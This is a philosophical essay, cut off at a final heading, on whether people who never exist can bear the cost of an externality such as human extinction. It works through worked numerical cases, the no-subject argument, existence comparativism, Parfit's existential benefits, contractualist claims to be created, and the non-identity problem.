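# Whether merely possible people can be victims of an externality

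## What an externality is, and why extinction is a hard case

An externality is an uncompensated cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Air pollution is the textbook example of a harmful one. A factory owner weighs wages, fuel and sales, but not the harm to people who breathe the smoke. Economists use the concept to explain why markets produce too much of some harmful things, and governments use it to justify taxes and regulation.

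Human extinction looks like the largest possible externality. Whoever caused it would harm everyone else alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing those generations harms anyone. A merely possible person is someone who never exists but would have existed if a different choice had been made. It is not obvious that such a person can be harmed, since there is never anyone to harm. The answer affects how much harm decision-makers are responsible for when they risk extinction, as those developing advanced AI may.

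### Costs among people who all exist

The simplest way to explain an externality is as a gap between private cost and social cost. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an introductory article for the International Monetary Fund, defines the private cost as what the producer pays. The social cost is the private cost plus every cost to other people, which near a smokestack includes a home owner's lower quality of life, higher medical bills and lost tourist business. A producer who considers only the private cost will produce too much.

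Economists have never settled on a stricter definition, as Berta showed in *On the definition of externality as a missing market* (2017). In general equilibrium theory, the mathematical study of all the markets in an economy at once, the definition that lasted came from Kenneth Arrow. He defined an externality as an unpriced effect of one agent's activity on another agent's welfare. Mathematically, one person's utility (a number for how well that person does) depends directly on what somebody else does. Ben's utility might be written u(x, a), where x is what Ben consumes and a is Ann's unpriced action. Berta describes continuing disputes over whether the effect must be unintended and whether the recipient must lack control over it. However these disputes are resolved, an externality requires an affected party, meaning a person other than the decision-maker whose welfare the decision changes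 without payment.

Suppose a bar stays open an extra hour for live music. The owner earns 30 from the hour, and the tenant upstairs loses sleep worth 40 to her. The owner doesn't bear her loss, so the band plays. If she paid him 35 to close on time, each would be 5 better off than with the music, since he would get 35 instead of 30 and she would get sleep worth 40 for 35. One state Pareto dominates another when at least one person prefers it and no one disprefers it, and a state is efficient when no available alternative dominates it. The noisy night is inefficient because the quiet night with the payment Pareto dominates it.

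Internalising an externality means making the decision-maker pay a price equal to the external cost. Helbling traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 suggested taxing polluters in proportion to the harm they do to others. A charge of 40 for the extra hour would turn the owner's gain of 30 into a loss of 10, so he would close on time. If the music earned him 60, he would pay the charge and carry on. That would also be efficient, even if the tenant received none of the money, because she could not offer him enough to stop. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining, as the tenant did with her 35. According to Helbling, this requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs, and no uncertainty or private information about the deal.

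If the music earns 60 and the tenant gets nothing, she is worse off than on a quiet night, so the noisy night does not Pareto dominate the quiet one. But the owner could compensate her in full and still come out ahead. A weaker criterion, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, requires only that such compensation be possible. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, notes that economists also call it the potential Pareto improvement test. Much cost-benefit analysis relies on it, since if a project's total gains exceed its total losses in money, the gainers could compensate the losers.

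All of this assumes that the same people exist whichever option the decision-maker picks, as they obviously do in the bar example. In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, the philosopher Broome points out that the Pareto principle depends on the same people existing in both alternatives.

An externality can affect people who do not yet exist when the decision is made. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* extends external effects from factories to consumers, using antibiotics as an example. Needless use of these drugs helps resistant bacteria to spread, and some of the patients they will later fail to cure are not yet born. The ordinary theory of externalities can readily include these patients because they will exist, fall ill, and be worse off than if the drugs still worked.

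### Whom an extinction event touches

If an event a few decades from now killed everyone, many people alive today would die in it and lose the rest of their lives. So would people born between now and then. A child born ten years from now who dies in the event at twenty does not exist when somebody makes the decision that leads to it, but she will exist, and she loses most of a life. Her position resembles that of the future patient with the resistant infection. (Which children are born may itself depend on the decision, a complication philosophers call the non-identity problem.) The people who would have been born after the date of the event, had it not happened, do not die in it because they never exist.

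Almost everyone agrees that extinction would harm the people killed, whether they are alive now or born before it happens. The exceptions are a few philosophers who doubt that death harms the person who dies. The main dispute is about the people who would never be born.

The AI case complicates even the undisputed part, because the developer would be among the dead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. In the usual externality a third party bears the whole cost, but in Tan's model a catastrophe costs each player an amount D. The social cost is therefore 2D, while a player who takes full account of his own ruin counts only D, so he deploys too early even though he has every reason to fear the outcome. By the definition above, his own loss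 is a private cost, and only the loss to other people is external. The total of 2D covers only the two players and not people who would have been born later. Whether it should include them is the question at issue.

Many people think the deaths of billions would not be the only terrible thing about extinction, as Mogensen remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, though they agree less about what else would be. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) distinguishes four possible reasons why extinction would be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological traumas. She writes as a contractualist, someone who judges an act by whether the individuals it affects could reasonably reject the principle behind it. She argues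 that only the last two reasons are admissible on this view, so preventing people from being born does not in itself make extinction wrong.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with her positive account of what makes extinction wrong, but object to excluding merely possible people. They find nothing inherent in this kind of contractualism that stops its adherents from giving weight to those people's interests, so anyone who wants to leave them out needs a further argument.

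### The mixed case and the pure case

Two invented examples show how much can depend on the answer. Each number stands for how well a person's whole life goes, in units that work like money, so one person's gain can be set against another's loss. The outcomes are certain to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed case, no project | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Mixed case, project goes ahead | 70 | 45 | never exists |
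| Pure case, Cal comes into existence | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Pure case, Cal does not | 50 | 50 | never exists |

In the mixed case, Ann is a developer deciding whether to go ahead with a risky project. She and Ben are necessary persons, meaning that they exist whichever option she chooses. Cal is a contingent person because he will be born only if Ann does not go ahead. If she does, he never exists and is a merely possible person.

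If we count only Ann and Ben, the project gives Ann 20 and costs Ben 5, a net gain of 15. Ben's loss is an ordinary externality. Ann could pay him 10, which would leave her with 60 and him with 55, both better off than without the project. A charge of 5 would internalise the cost, and Ann would pay it and proceed. If we also count Cal's 60 as a loss, the external cost rises from 5 to 65 and exceeds Ann's gain by 45. A charge equal to that cost would stop the project, even though Ann's gain and Ben's loss are the same as before.

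Ann and Ben together have a net gain of 15, so the project is a net loss if Cal's absence counts as a loss of more than 15, a quarter of his lifetime welfare of 60. Someone who thinks that a life never begun matters much less than a life cut short could therefore still reject Ann's project.

Current practice would permit Ann's project. Broome observes that the evaluations behind practical decisions almost always ignore changes in population, which he thinks is a mistake. His own example has the opposite result. A policy makes one of four existing people worse off and adds a fifth person, and evaluators using the usual method reject it because they leave the fifth person out.

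The philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a similar case, which Roberts (2025) presents with numbers in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* Everyone alive can take a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile. If they all take it, each existing person's life improves from 8 to 10, and a great many future people who would have had lives at 10 never exist. Unlike Ann's project, the pill leaves nobody in Ben's position, because every existing person gains. Among existing people, the world with the pill therefore Pareto dominates the world without it, and no compensation is needed. Roberts reports that the philosopher Jeff McMahan nonetheless thinks taking the pill makes things worse. He thinks the explanation has to refer to the people who will never exist, because nobody else has a complaint.

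In the pure case, existing people neither gain nor lose. Ann and Ben have 50 either way, and the choice determines only whether Cal exists. If Cal cannot be an affected party, preventing his existence has no external cost and there is nothing to internalise. If he can, and his absence counts in full, the external cost is 60. The mixed case is closer to real decisions, but a reader's reaction to it may come from sympathy for Ben or distaste at Ann's profit, neither of which can explain a reaction to the pure case.

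Roberts uses a comparison of the same form, in which existing people are at 10 in both outcomes and additional people either have lives at 10 or never exist. She distinguishes antinatalists, who rank the outcome with the additional people as worse, from pronatalists, who rank it as better. She favours a neutral position, on which neither outcome is better, provided no other available outcome would have been better still for the additional people.

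### The argument that nobody bears the cost

The case for leaving Cal out can be put in three premises.

1. An externality is a cost to someone else.
2. A cost to someone leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. A person who never exists is not worse off than they would otherwise have been.

So preventing someone's existence imposes no externality on them.

If he never exists, Cal cannot be the victim of an externality, provided three premises are true: an externality on him must be a cost to him, a cost to him must leave him worse off, and he is not worse off if he never exists.

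Premise 1 is close to a definition. Arrow's version refers to the welfare of another agent, and Pigou's tax to the harm done to others. Premise 2 describes how economists ordinarily measure a cost. The tenant above the bar loses 40 because her night with the music is worth 40 less to her than her night without it. Premise 3 rests on the thought that being worse off requires two levels of welfare, one lower than the other. If Ann's project goes ahead, Cal has no welfare level, not even zero, and the utility function that would record the effect of Ann's action on him has no value. Counting his loss as 60 assumes that never existing can be placed on the same scale as a life, at zero. Someone who accepts premise 3 will say that the second calculation in the mixed case went wrong by making that assumption.

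The argument is closely related to the person-affecting intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes this as the view that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. That view is about wrongness, but the three premises concern only where a cost falls, so they do not imply that Ann may do as she likes about Cal. Ben's 5 still counts, and so does the whole cost to the people who would die in an extinction event.

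Each premise is disputed. Roberts denies premise 3 because she accepts existence comparativism, the view that existing with a good life can be better for a person than never existing, so that never existing can be worse. On her reading, McMahan rejects this comparison and so does not dispute premise 3, but he still regards a happy person's existence as a benefit to that person, which extinction would withhold. Applied to externalities, his view implies that premise 2 is false, since a person could miss out on something that matters for their own sake without being worse off than they would otherwise have been.

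Other philosophers deny premise 1. They hold that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular. If they are right, a decision could have an external cost that nobody bears. Unlike someone who gives either of the other two replies, someone who denies premise 1 can agree that Cal is no victim and still count the loss of his life as an external cost.

Showing that Cal bears a cost also doesn't settle how much that cost should weigh. Roberts uses "existential loss" for the loss a person sustains in a world where they never exist, and contrasts it with ordinary losses such as the injuries of someone hit by a car. She argues that one can at least credibly hold that existential losses have no moral significance, even though they are losses to the people concerned. If they have none, Ann's project could impose a cost of 60 on Cal without that cost being a reason to call the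 outcome worse.

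## Whether a person who never exists can be worse off

Premise 3 was that a person who never exists is not worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers have mostly approached it by asking whether existing can be better for a person than never existing. Existence comparativists think it can, but several of the best-known comparativists hold that Cal gains by existing and yet loses nothing if he never exists. They therefore reject what may seem an immediate refutation of premise 3, that if a life at 60 is better for Cal than no life, Ann's project makes him worse off by 60.

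### The no-subject argument

Broome argues that it cannot be better for a person to live than never to have lived. If it were better, then never living would have been worse for her, but in that case there would have been "no her for it to be worse for". Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) quote this passage in *The value of existence* and find the same worry in Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

They also collect a slightly different objection, that never existing has no value for a person to compare a life with. The philosopher David Heyd objects that the comparison presupposes such a value. Jan Narveson asked whom we are comparing the happy newborn with, himself before birth or perhaps an alter ego. The economist Partha Dasgupta denied that the unborn are a class of people, so he thought it made no sense to assign them any level of wellbeing, even zero.

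Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, separate the argument into its parts. Applied to Cal, they are:

- *Converse*: if existing is better for Cal than never existing, then never existing is worse for Cal than existing.
- *Accessibility*: if never existing is worse for Cal than existing, it would still be worse for him if he never existed.
- *No welfare*: a person who never exists has no level of welfare.
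- *No comparison*: nothing is better or worse than anything else for a person who never exists.

Suppose existing were better for Cal than never existing. By Converse, never existing would then be worse for him, and by Accessibility, this would be true even in the state where he never exists. The No Comparison principle rules that out, so existing is not better for him.

Converse is hard to deny, because "x is worse than y" just means "y is better than x". The replies therefore reject one of the other parts, and which one they reject matters a good deal for externalities. Premise 3 requires only that nothing is worse for Cal in the state where he never exists, so it does not depend on Accessibility. Someone who rejects Accessibility can still say that existing is better for Cal, but rejecting it does not refute premise 3.

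Bad lives are much of the reason people look for a flaw in the no-subject argument. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines that either Sam will exist and suffer for fifty years, or Sam will never exist. If the no-subject argument works, it has the hard-to-believe implication that existing cannot be worse for Sam than never existing, because if Sam never existed, there would be no Sam for whom that was better.

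### Comparisons that hold only for people who exist

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject Accessibility. They treat "better for" as a relation among two states and a person, which can hold only if all three exist. The states are abstract, so both exist whichever of them comes about, but a person is concrete and exists only if alive. If Cal is alive, all three exist, so his life can be better for him than never existing, and never existing can be worse for him. If Cal never exists, the relation lacks one of its terms and does not hold, so never existing is not worse for him.

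They replace Accessibility with a two-clause principle. If a person exists in both A and B, A is better for them than B only if B would be worse for them than A were B to come about. If the person exists in A but not B, A can be better for them than B even though B would not be worse for them if it came about.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that preferences already work the way the second clause describes, although the clause may look like an exception designed to avoid the problem. Ben can prefer his life to never having existed. He would have had no preferences if he had never existed, but nobody concludes from this that he does not prefer his life now. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that Accessibility seems obvious because we nearly always compare outcomes that both contain the person.

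The no-subject argument may also prove too much, an objection that Greaves and Cusbert (2021) press against what they call the Metaphysical Argument in *Comparing existence and non-existence*. The tenant above the bar is better off on a quiet night than on a noisy one. In some other possible world her parents never met, so she does not exist and nothing is better or worse for her. If a comparison between two outcomes must hold in every possible world or in none, then a quiet night is not better for her in our world either. By the same reasoning, no outcome is better than any other for anyone who might not have existed.

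A defender can answer that the comparison need hold only in the two states being compared, which is all that Accessibility requires. The tenant exists on both nights, so she keeps her preference for quiet. But the defender then concedes that the truth of a comparison can depend on which world is actual, and needs a further reason why it cannot vary between the state with Cal and the state without him. The later version of the chapter, *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022), says that anyone who denies the Metaphysical Argument's first premise must accept this contingency.

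Arrhenius and Rabinowicz still have to explain how a life can be better for Cal than a state in which he has no welfare. They propose asking what his guardian angel would prefer for his sake. If Cal exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one in which his welfare is higher. She also prefers a life with positive welfare to no life, and no life to a life with negative welfare. On the more ambitious version of the proposal, "A is better for Cal than B" means that one ought to prefer A to B for Cal's sake. They admit that this may be circular, because preferring something for Cal's sake may just mean caring only about what is better for him.

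A more technical worry is that a person benefits from a state's coming about, not from the state itself, which is an abstract object. Cal's existence and his never existing cannot both come about, so they could never stand in a relation to each other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the same is true of any two incompatible outcomes. If the objection worked, it would also rule out saying that the quiet night is better than the noisy one.

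Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise what seems to be the most serious objection to this position. Before Ann decides, Cal's guardian angel wants him to exist. If "better for Cal" means what the angel prefers for him, never existing is worse for him. But once Ann has irrevocably decided and Cal will never exist, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz have to say that never existing is not worse for him. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find it very implausible that Ann's decision could make the comparison stop holding. The guardian angel does seem hard to reconcile with the three-place relation, because she can rank the outcomes without knowing whether Cal will ever exist, whereas the relation requires him to exist. If her ranking settles what is better for Cal, there is less reason to deny that he loses when the worse outcome comes about.

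Nils Holtug also rejects Accessibility, because he holds that someone who never exists cannot have any properties, including the property of something being worse for him. Yet according to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, he recognises what he calls extrinsic harm. We harm a person extrinsically by failing to create him if existing would have been intrinsically better for him and would not have harmed him intrinsically. So Holtug can say that Ann's project harms Cal while agreeing that never existing is not worse for Cal. In the externality argument, he keeps premise 3 and has grounds to reject premise 2. It is not obvious that he can hold both claims about Cal, since being harmed also looks like a property, and someone who never exists cannot have one.

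More recent work has not shown that a person can lose by never existing, even if a person can gain by existing. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends comparing a person's existence with never having existed, but only if the person exists. It therefore supports Cal's claim, at the end of a good life, that it was better for him to have lived. The defence does not apply if he never lives.

### Replies on which Cal does lose

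Roberts replies more directly by assigning never existing a welfare level of zero. In a passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, she considers Nora, whose life has negative wellbeing. Where Nora does not exist, she has no properties, and Roberts takes this empty set to add up to zero wellbeing. Never existing would therefore have been better for Nora than her life. Cal would likewise go from 60 to zero. This is the figure used in the mixed and pure cases to count his absence in full.

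Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call it nonsensical to assign any level of wellbeing to someone in a state where she does not exist. They also think Roberts contradicts herself, since having zero wellbeing is a property and she has just said that Nora has no properties. A man without a bank account has no money in the bank, but that does not mean he has an account with a balance of zero. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, is equally firm that nothing has value for you if you do not exist, "not even neutral value".

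Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also report Bykvist's worry that if we treated everyone who might have existed like an existing person with zero wellbeing, the world would contain a huge amount of inequality that no one has noticed.

In *Being and Betterness*, Johansson (2010) agrees with Roberts and Holtug that existing can be better for a person than never existing, but he thinks they are wrong about the metaphysics and the theory of value.

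Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that Cal can be worse off without having a welfare level. They accept Converse, Accessibility and No welfare, but weaken No comparison. On their version, nothing can be better or worse for a person who exists in none of the states under consideration, actual or counterfactual. Cal exists in one of the two states Ann is choosing between, so the restriction does not apply to him. If she goes ahead, never existing is worse for him, and it remains worse afterwards.

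Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve support this with examples of how we talk about what might have been. We can discuss whether it is worse for Pope Francis not to have married. We can also discuss the further children Nelson would have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar, provided we describe them well enough to identify them. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find the claim that not being born was worse for Nelson's hypothetical son no more mysterious than the claim about the Pope. They argue that in ordinary talk, a person is a set of possible descriptions that share one identity across the states we are discussing, rather than just a concrete object in the actual world. The person may not exist in some of those states.

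If staying single was worse for the Pope, an actual man went without a good marriage, whereas there is only a description of Nelson's son, and a description cannot go without anything. In discussing an earlier draft, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make a similar point against treating persons as abstract objects, which have no bodies and cannot be happy or sad. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can reply that they mean how an evaluator ranks outcomes for someone's sake, which does not require that person to exist. This reply seems right, and it shows that Ann can rank the outcomes from Cal's point of view, but it is less clear that it shows Cal bears a cost.

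On their view, the size of the loss also depends on the level of welfare at which living is exactly as good for a person as never existing, which the examples took for granted. If that level is 0, Cal loses 60. If it is 20, he loses 40. Ann's project in the mixed case gives her and Ben a net gain of 15, so with Cal included it is still a net loss as long as the level is below 45.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that we can locate the level from welfare alone. A man whose life is mostly struggle may reasonably think his existence very valuable because he acted well and pursued noble aims. A repentant villain may think poorly of his own life even though his welfare was high. If people's own judgements determine the level, Cal is a difficult case because he never judges his own life.

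One could instead supply the missing subject by adopting a different view of what exists. Timothy Williamson holds that everything exists necessarily, so a Cal who is never born still exists as a merely possible person, neither concrete nor abstract. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note that he leaves open whether anything could be better or worse for such an entity. David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours, in which case Cal is alive in one of them and the no-subject argument does not apply. Ingmar Persson also treats people who never exist as merely possible beings, a position Bykvist and Campbell (2020) discuss in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*. These views give Cal a loss, or at least leave room for one, but anyone who wanted to charge Ann for it would first have to defend very controversial metaphysics.

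Greaves and Cusbert suggest analysing "better for Cal" as a relation between two possible lives, meaning two ways that things might go for him. Cal is not one of the things related, so his absence from the actual world does not prevent the comparison from being true. This answers the no-subject argument but does not settle whether Cal is worse off never existing. That depends on whether never existing counts as a way for things to go for him and, if so, where it ranks. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* lists Cusbert and Greaves as comparativists, citing work from 2016, but their analysis is compatible with either answer.

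### Existential benefits

Like McMahan, Parfit doesn't claim that existing is better for a person than never existing, but he holds that coming into existence with a life worth living can still benefit that person. He adopts McMahan's term for this, "existential benefit". The natural objection is that an outcome benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. Parfit replies that most good things are good because of what they are like in themselves. How good a sports team is depends on how it does against other teams, but friendship is good in itself, even though having friends is also better than having none. A happy life can likewise be good for the person who lives it without being better for him than never existing.

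Parfit's argument from bad lives is the most persuasive part of his case. If Sam already existed and we made his life full of suffering, we would be harming him. Creating him with the same life would be no less bad for him. This doesn't require that he would have been better off never existing, because the badness is all in the suffering. Parfit then argues that anyone who accepts harms of this kind should accept the corresponding benefits, since it would be odd if harms were intrinsic but benefits were always comparative.

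Bykvist similarly holds that by creating people we can create things that are good or bad for them, but we cannot make them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

None of this means that Cal loses anything. Parfit writes that never existing "could not even be bad for us", and he contrasts it with being killed. Killing harms a person because the rest of that person's life would have been good, even though the dead no longer exist and so are not badly off. Cal never has a life that could be cut short, so Cal cannot be harmed in this way.

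The views disagree about two separate questions, as the pure case shows.

| View | If Cal exists, is that better for him? | If Cal never exists, does he bear a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Broome's no-subject argument | No | No |
| McMahan, Parfit, Bykvist | Good for him, but not better | No |
| Arrhenius and Rabinowicz | Yes | No |
| Holtug | Yes | Not worse off, but extrinsically harmed |
| Roberts | Yes | Yes, 60 |
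| Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve | Yes | Yes, 60 if a life at 0 is equivalent to none |
| Greaves and Cusbert | Open | Open |

In ordinary economics the two questions have the same answer. The tenant's gain from a quiet night and her loss from a noisy one are both 40, because she is upstairs on both nights. An economist can therefore treat a benefit someone would have had as a loss to them if they don't get it.

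On the views in the second and third rows, that move fails for Cal. If Ann holds back, her decision gives him an external benefit, worth 60 on the scale of the examples. If she goes ahead, it imposes no external cost on him, so Ben's loss is the only external cost. Someone who says the project deprives Cal of a good life is assuming that he exists in both outcomes.

Everyday language makes it easy to think, mistakenly, that a person who never exists can be worse off. People say things like "it would have been worse for me never to have been born", and it doesn't sound absurd. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz explain that the speaker is asserting a comparison that holds in the actual world, where the speaker exists, and implying that the other state did not come about. The speaker need not accept that the other state would have been worse for anyone if it had come about.

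The benefit can still matter when we compare outcomes. On Parfit's Wide Principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited people. If Cal exists, he gets a good life, a benefit that no one gets if he doesn't. So what would be good for Cal can give Ann a reason to hold back, even though going ahead would not be worse for him.

### A claim to be created

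Perhaps Cal can be a victim without being worse off. If he has a claim on Ann to be created, her project denies him something she owes him.

Contractualists have generally rejected such claims. T. M. Scanlon, whose theory Finneron-Burns applies to extinction, does not let impersonal values count against a moral principle. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, Finneron-Burns argues from there that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account, which we do by considering the burdens a principle would place on them. If we follow a principle that permits us not to create someone, that person never exists to bear a burden, so nobody has a standpoint from which to demand a justification. Following Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself.

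One could respond that never existing is a burden after all, because it is worse for Cal than a good life. Beard and Kaczmarek don't rely on this response, because almost any principle affects who will exist and so would burden people who never exist. If they could all reject the principles that burden them, hardly any principles would survive. Beard and Kaczmarek attribute the response both to Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve and to Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, but only Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that if Cal never existed, this would be worse for him.

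Beard and Kaczmarek's own reply starts from existential benefits. A person's interests include receiving benefits as well as avoiding burdens. In the outcome where Cal exists, he has a good life and is glad of it. If Ann adopts a principle on which he never exists, the reasons he has in the outcome where he does exist count against that principle. Beard and Kaczmarek stress that these reasons belong to someone who exists in one of the available outcomes, so they are not attributing reasons to a non-existent person.

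They answer Weinberg's point with the example of a life worse than nothing. It would be in a person's interest not to come into existence with such a life. So interests can bear on creation, and what matters is the kind of life the person would have.

Johann Frick, the other contractualist they oppose, relies on the intuition that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. One of his reasons is Broome's observation that when people value road safety, they ignore the descendants of those whose lives it saves, although the descendants' total wellbeing would be much greater. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we ignore these people because we know so little about what their lives would be like. When we do know, as with genetic screening to spare future people from disabilities, we count the effect.

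A claim to be created is problematic because an unmet claim needs a holder. Broome describes duties of justice as owed to particular people, so whenever someone acts unjustly, they do somebody an injustice. If Ann holds back, Cal exists and can have a claim, but she has already satisfied it. If she goes ahead, Cal never exists and so has no claim for her to deny. The claim could therefore exist only when someone had met it. Broome doubts that there are "self-destroying" rights, which cease to exist when someone does what they require. A right to be created would be peculiar in the opposite way, since it would cease to exist when someone violated it.

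Pointing to the Cal who would have existed does not help much. He would have been glad of his life, and that may well give Ann a reason to create him. But a reason to benefit someone is weaker than a debt to him. Beard and Kaczmarek go further and say that failing to bring about the good outcome would be bad for the people who miss out, and a kind of harm to them. They draw on Parfit for this, but he denied that never existing could be bad for anyone.

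Parfit discusses the No Complainants Claim, on which an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. He thinks it has some moral force but covers only part of morality. If we create people with good lives, they have reasons to be grateful to us. He concedes that it may matter more to avoid giving people reasons for regret, but regards this as a difference of degree. Parfit's view seems to explain Ann's reason better than a claim does, because she can do something good for Cal, but no one has a complaint if she doesn't.

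Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe a case that makes claims to be created look even less like ordinary claims. Fiona and Georgina both exist, but only one of them can have a treatment, which would give Fiona a life at 70 or Georgina a life at 69. Whoever misses out has a life at 0. Fairness plausibly requires giving them equal chances. Now suppose that neither exists, and that we can create either Fiona at 70 or Georgina at 69. If Georgina had the same sort of claim, we would owe her an equal chance of existing. But it is hard to believe that simply creating Fiona would be unfair to Georgina.

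Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve infer that benefits to people whose existence depends on our choice may not have the same moral force as benefits to people who exist anyway, though they say they cannot explain why. Beard and Kaczmarek also allow claims to comparative benefits to take greater or lesser priority over claims to exist. So even if Cal could have a claim without ever existing, Ann might be entitled to give her own gain and Ben's loss more weight per unit than Cal's 60.

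## The non-identity problem, and how it differs from never existing

Premise 2 was that a cost to someone leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Cal is a poor test of the premise because, if Ann goes ahead, he never exists to be well or badly off. A better test is someone who exists, suffers because of another person's decision, and is still no worse off than she would otherwise have been. If most large decisions change who is born, there will be many such people.

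### How a policy changes who is born

Parfit (1984) begins *The Non-Identity Problem* with the fact that each person grew from a particular egg and a particular sperm, one of millions. If your parents had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have joined, so the child would have been somebody else and you would never have existed. A delay of a few seconds would almost certainly have meant a different sperm too, but the egg would have been the same, and one could argue about whether the child was you. Parfit uses a month because he wants a claim that nobody disputes.

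The claim doesn't depend on any one theory of identity. Some philosophers hold that you could not have grown from different cells. Others think you could have had different parents, if another couple had produced a child sufficiently like you. Parfit points out in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that those who hold the second view still agree that no other couple would in fact have had such a child.

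Small causes can change when children are conceived. Parfit's example is the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so shifted the timing of thousands of conceptions. A policy that alters the standard of living also alters whom people marry and when they have children. Those children later have children of their own, so the share of people who owe their existence to the policy keeps growing. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries it would plausibly include everyone in the community. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

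### Broken glass, nuclear waste and depleted resources

Someone not yet born can be an ordinary victim. In one of Parfit's examples, he leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unharmed. The example stipulates that it would have been the same child, though one might doubt this because conception is so sensitive to timing. The child is worse off than she would have been otherwise, so her injury is a cost under premise 2.

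Parfit uses nuclear waste to show how the same injury can fall outside premise 2. In one case, a lazy technician doesn't check a storage tank, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. We can suppose that the same people would have been born if he had checked it. In the other case, a community chooses between two energy policies, both completely safe for two centuries. The risky one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living at first but later leads to a similar catastrophe. By then, nobody alive would have been born under the safe policy.

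Suppose Dora dies young in the leak, with a lifetime welfare of 45, and Eli is the person who would have been born in her place under the safe policy.

| | Dora | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Technician checks the tank | 80 | never exists |
| Technician doesn't check | 45 | never exists |
| Safe policy | never exists | 80 |
| Risky policy | 45 | never exists |

The technician makes Dora worse off by 35. The risky policy gives her exactly the same life and death. The leak it leads to is worse for her, but by premise 2 the choice of policy is not, because without that policy she would not have existed and her life is well worth living. If existing can be better for her than never existing, and never existing counts as zero, the policy even benefits her by 45.

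Parfit's other main example is a choice between depleting and conserving resources. Suppose people's quality of life is now 50. If they conserve, it will be 55 for the next two centuries and 90 for many centuries after that. If they deplete, it will be 60 throughout. After the first two centuries, quality of life will then be 30 lower than under conservation, but the people alive then would never have existed if the community had conserved, so depletion is worse for none of them. In Parfit's milder version, Lesser Depletion, the later people are still much better off than we are now, say at 75.

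Nuclear waste that poisons people downstream is a standard externality. A regulator who accepted premise 2 would charge the technician 35 for Dora's death and charge the community nothing for it. The community would escape the charge only because its decision was large enough to change who was born. Davidson draws a related contrast in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*. We readily treat air pollution that crosses a border as a wrongful harm to the people on the other side, but it is harder to say the same about damage to future generations, partly because climate policy affects who will live. It's hard to believe that the cost of a radiation leak could depend on whether the decision behind it changed who was born. The case seems to me a serious reason to doubt premise 2, at least as a general account of what it is to bear a cost.

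Premise 2 also affects how many victims an extinction event has. A child might be born ten years after the decision that leads to extinction and die in the event at twenty. If the decision changed when her parents conceived, premise 2 implies that it did not harm her, even though she seemed clearly to be a victim. Over a few decades this would exclude only some of the dead, since everyone alive at the time of the decision still counts, as does anyone whose conception it didn't affect.

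### Why Dora's case differs from Cal's

Dora exists, and the leak kills her, but she could not have had a better life under the other policy, whereas Cal never exists. To show that Dora bears a cost, we would have to allow that someone can bear a cost without being worse off. That would not show that Cal bears one unless a cost can also fall on someone who never exists.

We could replace premise 2 with the weaker claim that a cost to someone makes that person worse off, puts them in a bad condition, or violates one of their rights. Dora may then be a victim. But a defender of the original argument can revise premise 3 to say that a person who never exists is not worse off, is not in a bad condition, and has no rights. The conclusion about Cal then follows as before, so a counterexample to premise 2 may barely weaken the argument about extinction.

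Eli's case complicates this, because under the risky policy he never exists, although he would otherwise have had a life at 80. He is in the same position as Cal, except that somebody else lives instead. An objection to the risky policy based on what happens to Dora won't apply to extinction, but one based on the better life Eli would have had might.

Parfit argues that the objection has to be about people like Eli. He imagines two women, Sarah and Clare. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that has no early effects but kills at forty. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who lives to eighty. Most of us think that Sarah may have her child and that Clare ought to wait. Yet if Clare doesn't wait, her child and Sarah's will have the same lives, and their mothers will treat them the same way. The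 objection to Clare's choice must therefore concern the other child she could have had.

### Comparing the people who would live under each policy

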